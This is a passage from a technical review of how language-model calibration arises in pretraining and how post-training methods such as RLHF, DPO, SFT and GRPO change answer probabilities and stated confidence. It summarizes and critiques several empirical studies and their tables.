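Real reward training doesn't generally raise the model's probabilities to an exact power. If the calibrated model is the starting point and β is about 0.24, the reweighting formula for the RLHF objective gives 0.72, 0.19 and 0.08. Applying the same temperature of 2.5 to these gives 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21, which is close to the calibrated probabilities but not equal to them. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that training does apply an exact power if the reward is the model's own log-probability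 for its answer. A β of two-thirds then gives a power of exactly 2.5. Training on this reward uses no outside information about which answers are right.

The example also treats each answer as a single unit, but models write answers token by token. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sharpening every next-token choice is not the same as sharpening whole answers. In a version of their example, a model can start its answer with token *a* or token *b*. Only one answer starts with *a*, with probability 44%, and two start with *b*, at 28% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers makes *a* the more likely start (55%), but squaring the first-token probabilities makes *b* more likely (62%).

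If the two answers that start with b are different wordings of the same claim, that claim is the most probable, at 56%. Squaring the probability of each whole answer then makes the other claim the most probable, so accuracy could rise or fall. Confidence rises while accuracy stays flat, as in the table, only if each claim has one wording or sharpening acts on the probabilities of claims rather than wordings.

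Karan and Du also tested how much sharpening alone can do by sampling from sharpened versions of base models, without training them. Their method repeatedly rewrites a response from a random point onward and tends to keep versions with higher probability under the base model. On 500 competition mathematics problems, single responses were nearly as accurate as those of a model trained with GRPO, and on a set of programming problems they were more accurate. Sampling doesn't change the weights, so the base models already had all of this ability.

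The gains from power sampling may not come from the power itself. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained base models to match the sharpened distribution directly. The trained models matched it much more closely than sampling methods do, but their gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They conclude that the sampling methods work by finding responses to which the base model already assigns high probability. This still supports the view that the gains from sampling need no new knowledge, but it means that sharpening by an exact power is a poor description of how they arise.

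### Why base models end up calibrated about meanings

The log-loss argument applies directly to the model's prediction of the next token. This is enough for a multiple-choice question, where one letter is the whole answer. It isn't obvious that the same training would calibrate the model's confidence in an answer it could word in several ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group a model's sampled answers by meaning and use the share of samples in the largest group, a form of sampled agreement, as its confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, on questions where the largest group contains 70% of the samples, that group's answer should be right 70% of the time.

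Nakkiran and colleagues start from a connection between calibration and local loss optimality that Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) drew in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* A model is locally optimal if no simple adjustment to its outputs would lower its loss. Suppose that when a model's largest group has 70% of the samples, that group is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording in the group, so that the total falls to 60%, would reduce the log loss by about 0.023 nats per question. A miscalibrated model can therefore always be improved this way. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove the converse, so a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would help.

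*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a simpler version of the argument. If a model is miscalibrated at some probability threshold, multiplying every probability above that threshold by a single, suitably chosen factor lowers the loss. The argument covers only one threshold, so it guarantees less than a low expected calibration error would.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which is a much weaker assumption than that it finds the best possible model. Whether the adjustment is easy depends on whether the model can predict its own answer. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to start adjusting at the first token, and this requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model can compute this estimate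 at every point in the answer, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment, even if the model doesn't know which answer is correct.

This leads to three predictions:

- Base models that answer directly should be semantically calibrated, because they can usually predict what they are about to say.
- Post-training with RLHF, DPO or RLVR can break calibration, because these methods don't minimize log loss. SFT does minimize it, so the explanation still applies to SFT.
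- Writing out reasoning first can break calibration even in a base model, because the model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the work.

### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after written reasoning. They drew 50 samples per question at the models' normal temperature of 1. Every prompt included five worked examples, which helped base models answer in the intended form.

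Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error didn't depend noticeably on accuracy. Models were about as well calibrated when they answered in full sentences as when they gave short answers, as the theory predicts for models that can foresee the meaning of an answer before choosing its wording.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Most had been through several kinds of training, so we can't tell from these results which kind was responsible. A comparison of the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two related models, one after SFT and one after SFT followed by DPO, separates the stages better. The SFT version stayed fairly close to the base model in calibration, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Since the DPO version had also been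 through SFT, this suggests that preference training was the cause. However, the comparison covers only one lineage and includes neither RLHF with a reward model nor RLVR.

Base models that reasoned in writing before answering were underconfident on the mathematics problems, a less expected result. Their most common answer on GSM8K was almost always right, but many individual attempts went wrong, so far fewer than 100% of the samples agreed with it. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

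To test the proposed cause more directly, the researchers trained a small LoRA add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each style of answer. Each add-on learned to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of final answers that the base model would give. Where the add-on predicted well, the base model was well calibrated. Predictions were worst when the base model reasoned first and when the smallest model answered in sentences, and calibration was also poor in those cases. This correlation, from 15 combinations on one dataset, supports the explanation but does not prove it.

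### What the theory leaves open

The theory gives conditions under which a model should be calibrated, but it doesn't prove that a model trained on rewards must be miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues say that it "does not preclude" good calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR. In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, they say that instruction-tuning procedures "systematically" break calibration. The Mistral comparison doesn't support a claim that broad, because SFT is also a form of instruction tuning.

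Reward training can leave calibration intact in several ways. A strong KL penalty can keep the model's probabilities close to the base model's. Training can raise accuracy as much as confidence. The reward can also include a proper score such as the Brier score, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Sharpening could improve calibration if the model is initially underconfident, as the base models were when they reasoned about GSM8K problems. If the most common answer is nearly always right, training the model to give it more often brings confidence closer to accuracy.

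The derivation also covers only answer probability and sampled agreement. It leaves out stated confidence because a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on what confidence the model states. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that such a reward has no built-in bias toward overconfident or underconfident statements. Stated confidence could still drift during training, because the same weights produce both it and the answer.

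Reasoning complicates answer probability differently from agreement among sampled answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined three Qwen3 models that reasoned before making a decision. In almost all the sampled responses, the final decision token had a probability close to 1, whether the decision was right or wrong. RLVR therefore had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce. GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did but left the models overconfident, while SFT calibrated them much better.

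SFT doesn't guarantee calibration either. The theory requires low loss on new questions, and training for too long on a small dataset can raise that loss while the training loss keeps falling. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, image classifiers are often overconfident because their developers keep training as long as accuracy improves, even after the test loss has started to rise. Developers of language models usually stop pretraining before the test loss starts to rise.

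Finally, the theory assumes that the test questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions in the training text make wrong answers likely. Pretraining also puts much less pressure on a model to correct its confidence on rare subjects than on common ones. To be calibrated on several subjects at once, a model has to distinguish them and adjust its confidence for each. A confidence 10 points too high adds about 0.023 nats to the loss on each affected question, but if those questions make up one in 100,000 of the training data, correcting the error lowers the average loss by less than a millionth of a nat.

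## Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions

Theory implies that reward training can break calibration, but not that it must. Researchers can test what happens in practice directly by asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. In most such comparisons, the post-trained model is more accurate but worse calibrated. The results differ on which stage of training is responsible and whether the model's stated confidence is a better guide to correctness than its probabilities.

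### The first comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models, whose answer probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. In a quick side experiment, they tested versions of these models that Anthropic had trained further with RLHF. These versions' answer probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but applying a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on three tests.

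Adjusting the temperature does not change the order of the options, so the RLHF models must have kept most of the information in the base models' probabilities about which answers were doubtful. The same temperature worked on all three tests, which suggests that RLHF exaggerated the differences between options by a similar factor on all of them, as in the sharpening example with the district capitals. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

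The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities on part of MMLU before and after post-training. The ECE was 0.007 before and 0.074 after. The second plot is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that many developers use for RLHF. The plots show only the start and end of post-training, so they don't distinguish the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any earlier stage. They also don't show the model's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, OpenAI reports large accuracy gains from RLHF, though it didn't check whether the post-training data contained the test questions.

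Many developers of public chatbots didn't release token probabilities, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried asking the models how sure they were. They tested five RLHF models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In one condition they measured sampled agreement over ten answers per question. In another they asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. The table shows ECE for sampled agreement, then for stated confidence:

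| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower calibration error in 12 of the 15 cases. The error fell further when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, which cut GPT-4's error on SciQ to 0.056. Lower calibration error didn't always come with better discrimination. For Llama and Claude 1 on TriviaQA, stated confidence was worse than sampled agreement at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

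Adjusting the temperature helped much less here than in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. Fitting a temperature to GPT-4's sampled agreement on TruthfulQA lowered the ECE only from 0.445 to 0.334. The small number of samples may be part of the reason. An answer with a probability of 95% has a 60% chance of appearing in all ten samples. When it does, its measured confidence is 100%, and no temperature can reduce that.

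Most of these results come from post-trained models alone. Tian and colleagues had both the base and chat versions of only one model, Llama-2-70B, and the chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base version's.

### Whether demonstrations or preferences do the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained their own models to measure each training stage. They applied SFT to the base model LLaMA-7B for three passes through either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave its next token on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, supplying the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

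SFT generally made calibration worse with each pass through the data, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on OpenAssistant. RLHF caused no significant further loss of calibration, even after three passes.

This result can be consistent with the earlier ones because the studies compared different stages of training. Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI measured models at the end of RLHF, and neither comparison shows how much calibration was lost before RLHF began. Zhu and colleagues started RLHF from a model that SFT had already made overconfident, so there was less calibration left to lose. Their RLHF was also mild. It trained only a LoRA add-on, and in their SFT experiments LoRA prevented most of the calibration loss that full training caused. The preference data came from GPT-4's rankings rather than from people. Their result shows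 that RLHF can leave calibration unchanged, but it's weak evidence about the heavier training behind a commercial chatbot.

Other evidence suggests that the preference stage harms calibration. In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the SFT model stayed fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model didn't. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports significant overconfidence after DPO in a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Neither result covers RLHF with a separate reward model.

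*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) contradicts Zhu and colleagues on SFT as well. It reports that SFT produces well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and two kinds of reinforcement learning produce overconfidence. In its experiments, SFT raised the average AUROC of the models' confidence from 0.806 to 0.879.

The most likely explanation is that SFT improves calibration on questions like the training examples and can worsen it on others. The Alpaca data was generated from only 175 seed tasks, so many of its examples are similar, and Zhu and colleagues tested the model on quite different material. On MMLU, the model trained on the more varied OpenAssistant data was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, and became worse only with further passes. That pattern looks like overfitting to a small dataset rather than an inherent effect of training on demonstrations.

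*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared the calibration of LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some datasets but improved on more.

### Six pairs on the same exam

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave MMLU questions to six open base models and their post-trained versions, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of the four answer options.

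One study tested each post-trained model with and without its chat template, the fixed formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Post-trained models normally receive every prompt in this format. Earlier studies had used it only for the post-trained models, so some of the miscalibration they found might have come from the template rather than the training.

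| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained without template | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
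| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

(Both accuracy columns are without the template.)

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE, so it accounts for about a sixth of the total increase in ECE. Some of the accuracy gain may come from better handling of the question format, because the base models had no worked examples to follow.

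Qwen3 30B is the clearest case of confidence rising while accuracy hardly moves. Before post-training, its average confidence was within 4 points of its accuracy. Afterward, it answered 82% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of about 93%, assuming nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

That reading treats ECE as the calibration error of the model's top answer. According to the paper, ECE covers all four options, but some of the published figures are too large for that. With the template, Gemma 3 4B has an accuracy of 58.1% and a reported ECE of 0.421. A model with that accuracy that was always certain of its top answer would have an ECE of about 0.42 for the top answer, but only 0.21 over all four options.

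The sample also seems small. Most of the accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which would fit five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If so, Qwen3 30B's gain in accuracy amounts to two questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of a few hundredths on a sample of that size, so the base models may be better calibrated than the table suggests. The increases in ECE for the Qwen3 4B and Gemma models are much larger, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

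*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also finds that post-trained models are overconfident on MMLU, and uses the base model's confidence to correct their confidence without labeled answers.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then directly prompted the models for their confidence in each of the four answer options to a question. They used three methods: the probability of "True" when the model judges whether an option is correct, a percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

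The option appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had already given that answer, or in the user's turn. The post-trained models were more confident in the same option when it was presented as their own, by an average of 15.8 points for the probability of "True", 18.1 points for percentages and 26.8 points for phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The tendency also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options.

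Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That would be reasonable in ordinary use, where a model usually gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. In the experiment, though, three of the four answers presented as the model's own were wrong, and the model would never have given many of them. The wording of the prompts may also contribute, because one version used "your answer" and the other "the answer".

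The result runs against what sycophancy would predict. A model that mainly tried to please users would be more confident in the user's answers.

Moving the answer into the user's turn is a simple way to reduce the post-trained models' calibration error. It cut the average ECE for phrases from 0.50 to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34, and for percentages from 0.61 to 0.43, still slightly above the base models' 0.39.

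### Why stated confidence did so badly

Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among sampled answers. Here, stated confidence was much worse calibrated than answer probability. With the chat template, the average ECE on MMLU was 0.61 for confidence stated as a percentage and 0.22 for answer probability.

Much of the gap probably comes from which answers the researchers asked the models to rate. Tian and colleagues asked about the model's own best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, only a quarter of which are right. Suppose a model gets 85% of the questions right and assigns 90% confidence to any answer it sees. The same model would have an ECE of 0.05 when asked only about its best guess and 0.65 when asked about all four options.

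Answer probabilities can't fail this way because they must sum to 100% across the four options. Separate confidence judgments can add up to more, and when the options were presented as the model's own answers, the average confidences in the four summed to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. This may also explain why asking for four guesses at once helped in Tian and colleagues' experiments, since a model that lists the alternatives is less likely to give each a high probability.

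The two studies also differ in that Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples, and tested mostly large commercial models. Their results for Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only open model, were less consistent than those for GPT-4. Testing the models from the later study on their top answers alone would show how much of the disagreement remains.

Asking about every option is still informative, because a user may well ask a chatbot to confirm a wrong answer. The base models did poorly on this test too, but post-training increased the average error under all three methods, with or without the template.

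### Probabilities of success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested stated confidence in a different way, with questions that have no known answer. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam, and asked each model separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. Their score is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They interpret a positive skew as optimism, but the formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats the two outcomes alike. A model has a skew of +20 whether it gives success 70% and failure 50% or the reverse. A positive skew therefore shows that a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions. Similarly, the post-trained models on MMLU gave four competing options a total of more than 100%.

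Eleven of the comparisons pair a base model with its post-trained version. Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. The skew rose from −17.5 to +36.0 in the one Gemma pair and fell from +8.0 to +5.2 in the one Mistral pair.

A perfectly consistent model would have a skew of zero. Post-training moved five of the eleven models closer to zero and six further away. Qwen3 14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, while Llama 3.1 70B went from −3.1 to +12.2. So post-training changes stated probabilities a great deal, but not always in the same direction. The scenarios have no right answers, so the scores don't measure whether either version is calibrated.

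*SoundnessBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring optimism itself because it compares a model's verdicts on research proposals with experts' judgments. Under an ordinary prompt, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recognized 19.0% of unsound proposals and 92.5% of sound ones, while the post-trained version recognized 19.2% and 92.8%. Both versions were far too favorable, so post-training can't be the cause in this model. A harsher prompt made both too negative, especially the base version.

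### What changes inside the network

If post-training mostly rearranges what a base model already knows, its facts should stay where they were. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked inside base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to find out. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model to label each as true or false. The procedure has three steps:

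1. Run the model on the true statement and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the false statement.
3. Run it on the false statement again, replacing the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves toward "true".

Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the model uses the fact. For Llama, the maps of the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The map for the one set of facts that appeared in the SFT data changed as little as the others.

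Du and colleagues also moved activations between models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and develops some new ones. However, a new representation could be only another way of encoding a fact the base model already stored.

The models' internal signal for truth was also stable. Du and colleagues built a simple classifier from the base model's activations. It separated true from false statements in the post-trained Llama about as well as a classifier built from the post-trained model's own activations. Laubrock's probes gave a similar result.

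These results suggest that ordinary post-training leaves stored facts largely in place, at least simple, well-known ones such as which country a city is in. But the maps are averages over many statements, so they could miss a few facts that post-training added or damaged. They also provide little evidence about obscure facts.

The same study looked for the source of the change in confidence but didn't find it. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which are units in the last layers of a network that spread out or concentrate its output probabilities without changing their order. These neurons act much like a temperature, and adjusting the temperature had worked well to recalibrate the early RLHF models, so they were an obvious candidate. But the base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons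 can't explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because they compared the neurons' weights, not their activity. Changes in earlier layers could make the same neurons more active.

### Many changes at once

A released base model and its post-trained version have the same architecture and pretraining. If researchers test both in the same way, any difference between them must come from post-training. It could come from any part of post-training, because developers choose the stages, data and rewards together.

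Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen and Llama differ on *OptimismBench* because Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness. But the two companies' methods differ in many other ways that could explain the split equally well. The five Qwen pairs are also not independent tests, because one company trained them all, probably with similar methods. The eleven pairs come from four developers, so they are closer to four independent observations.

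Testing both versions the same way is also difficult, because base models often don't answer in the required form. In the same study, the two Llama 3.1 base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model 11% of the time, compared with 100% for its post-trained version. The base models' scores therefore describe only their usable answers.

Most of these studies also report a single calibration error for a whole test, which can hide confidence smoothing. The published averages for Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' six pairs of base and post-trained models don't show whether the added overconfidence occurs mostly in subjects the models know little about.

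## Training experiments on what makes confidence rise or fall

Researchers have varied one part of post-training while holding the rest fixed to find out which part changes confidence. They have traced overconfidence to reward models, preference pairs, correctness rewards and even supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They have also designed rewards that are higher when a model states its confidence truthfully. Training with these rewards is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it also tests whether the original reward caused it, since changing the reward should help if it did.

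### Reward models that favor confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the reward model contributes to overconfidence. They first compared two open SFT models with versions trained further with RLHF or DPO. The models answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a range of scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near 10.

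The test of the reward models used pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test set. Each answer was scored in two copies, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 added and the other with a score from 0 to 3. Both models tested, an ordinary reward model and a DPO model used as one, consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one in its pair. The copies differed only in the confidence score, so it must have caused the difference in ratings. Preference data rarely contains explicit confidence scores, so this bias is probably a side effect of something else that labelers like, such as an assured tone.

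Leng and colleagues then changed the reward in two ways, both using PPO for the reinforcement learning. PPO-M retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it favors high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C keeps the reward model but removes the confidence score before rating the answer. If the rating is r and the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is s, the reward is

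r + 2 × (r − recent average rating) × (s − 0.5)

When the model states 90% confidence, an answer rated one point above average gains 0.8 points, and an answer rated one point below average loses 0.8.

The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. In ordinary PPO, no training prompt included a request for the model's confidence. In the training runs shown in the next two columns, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did.

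| Test | SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional subjects in MMLU | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

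PPO with confidence prompts and PPO-M differ only in the reward model, and PPO-M had lower calibration error on all six tests. With the original reward model, Llama ended up stating full confidence almost every time. On GSM8K, for example, its accuracy (10.5%) and its expected calibration error (ECE, 89.5 points) add up to 100%, as they would if it stated full confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was exactly 0.5, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

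The results only weakly support Leng and colleagues' summary that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT did. For Llama, ECE fell on four of the six tests, probably because accuracy rose more than confidence. For Mistral 7B, ECE rose on five of the six, but by less than 0.02 each time. A reward model's bias toward high confidence scores evidently harms calibration most when the training prompts ask for such scores.

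The two remedies also barely changed how well Llama's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the six tests, its AUROC was 0.551 after SFT, 0.556 after PPO-M and 0.542 after PPO-C, where 0.5 is chance. So the remedies improved calibration mainly by lowering confidence overall.

### Preference training and concentration on one answer

Preference training also affects answer probability, even though no reward model takes that probability as input. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes poor calibration to preference collapse, the tendency of preference-trained models to favor certain responses excessively. According to the paper, this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

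Further fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant domain greatly reduced overconfidence on wrong answers and slightly increased confidence on right ones. The paper finds that most preference-trained models can regain good calibration this way without losing performance. The loss of calibration is therefore reversible, but this fine-tuning also gives the model new information, so the recovery doesn't show how much of the base model's calibration had survived.

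*Know When You're Wrong* isolates the training method better because it applied SFT, GRPO and DPO separately to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same data and number of steps. On four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On three tasks with open answers, it was the probability of "Yes" when the model judged whether its own answer was correct.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
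|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper's abstract states that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. DPO's drop in AUROC was large on GSM8K, from 0.773 to 0.629. Under GRPO, ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose, as expected if confidence hardly changed. The starting model was already overconfident because it had been through reinforcement learning.

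The training data included the "Is this answer correct?" questions themselves. SFT therefore trained the model's judgments with log loss, which favors calibrated probabilities, while GRPO rewarded the model for choosing the correct judgment. Both methods used the same questions and starting model, but log loss removed most of the calibration error, while the reward left most of it.

The difference matters for systems that use confidence to decide what to do next. In one experiment, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. The starting model did this 25% of the time with a threshold of 10%, and only 31% of the time with a threshold of 90%, because few answers had a confidence in between. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change in threshold raised the rate from 1.6% to 83.5%.

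### Correctness rewards

A biased reward model can't be the only cause of overconfidence, because models also become overconfident when a checker replaces the reward model. One of the clearest cases is in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Each training question came from HotpotQA and included eight paragraphs of text, but two-thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had to guess.

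The reward depended only on correctness, and the researchers asked the model to state its confidence only when they tested it. After training, its accuracy on six other sets of questions hardly changed, going from 53.3% to 53.9%, but the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence rose from about 93% to almost 100%. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

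Results were more mixed when Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Averaged over five mathematics tests, accuracy rose by 11 points and the ECE of answer probability fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but their measure of error due to overconfidence rose to 0.362. That is larger than the ECE itself, so they must have calculated it differently. For stated confidence, the ECE and the overconfidence measure both fell. Higher accuracy reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532, meaning that stated confidence became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

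Their proof that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model includes the change in confidence but not the change in accuracy. Suppose half of a model's responses have 90% confidence and are right 60% of the time, while the other half have 60% confidence and are right 30% of the time. If training eliminates the second kind, average confidence rises from 75% to 90%, which counts as harm to calibration in the proof. But accuracy also rises, from 45% to 60%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy stays at 30 points. The proof therefore doesn't show that accuracy and calibration must conflict during training, though they can.

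In January 2026, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* compared SFT with GRPO on 500 training examples per task, taking the probability of the final decision as confidence. GRPO's accuracy was about 3% higher than SFT's on average, but its confidence stayed close to 1. For Qwen3-1.7B on CommonsenseQA, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
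| Starting model | 67.5% | 0.299 |
| SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 |

Before training, the models already assigned the final decision a probability above 99% in at least 94% of sampled responses, so GRPO preserved their overconfidence rather than creating it.

Another experiment in the study explains why this confidence was so high. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different decision. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. Once the reasoning contains a decision, the model only copies it. The SFT models answered directly after the question, when their decision probability can still reflect doubt, so some of their advantage in calibration may come from skipping the reasoning.

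### Fine-tuning on what the model already knows

SFT doesn't always improve calibration, even though it minimizes log loss. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the effect depends on how much of the training material the model already knows. They adapted Gekhman and colleagues' method of sorting facts by whether a model can already answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal-sized sets of questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, with the share of known questions ranging from none to all.

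The more known questions a training set contained, the worse the model's calibration became on OpenBookQA and two other tests. Even replacing one-fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it worse. When all the questions were known, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together when all were unknown. After 600 steps, the AUROC was 0.77 for the model trained on known questions and 0.85 for the one trained on unknown questions.

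The training loss helps explain this pattern. If a model already gives the right option a 70% probability, training can lower the loss by raising that to 99%, without teaching the model anything about the subject. With an unfamiliar question, training first has to change the model's answer. This could also explain why Zhu and colleagues found that SFT on general instructions made LLaMA-7B more overconfident without much change in its accuracy.

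Gekhman and colleagues had found that training on unknown facts for too long makes a model forget facts it knew. The two results are compatible, because one concerns accuracy on open questions and the other concerns calibration on multiple-choice questions. But they have conflicting implications for a developer choosing training data.

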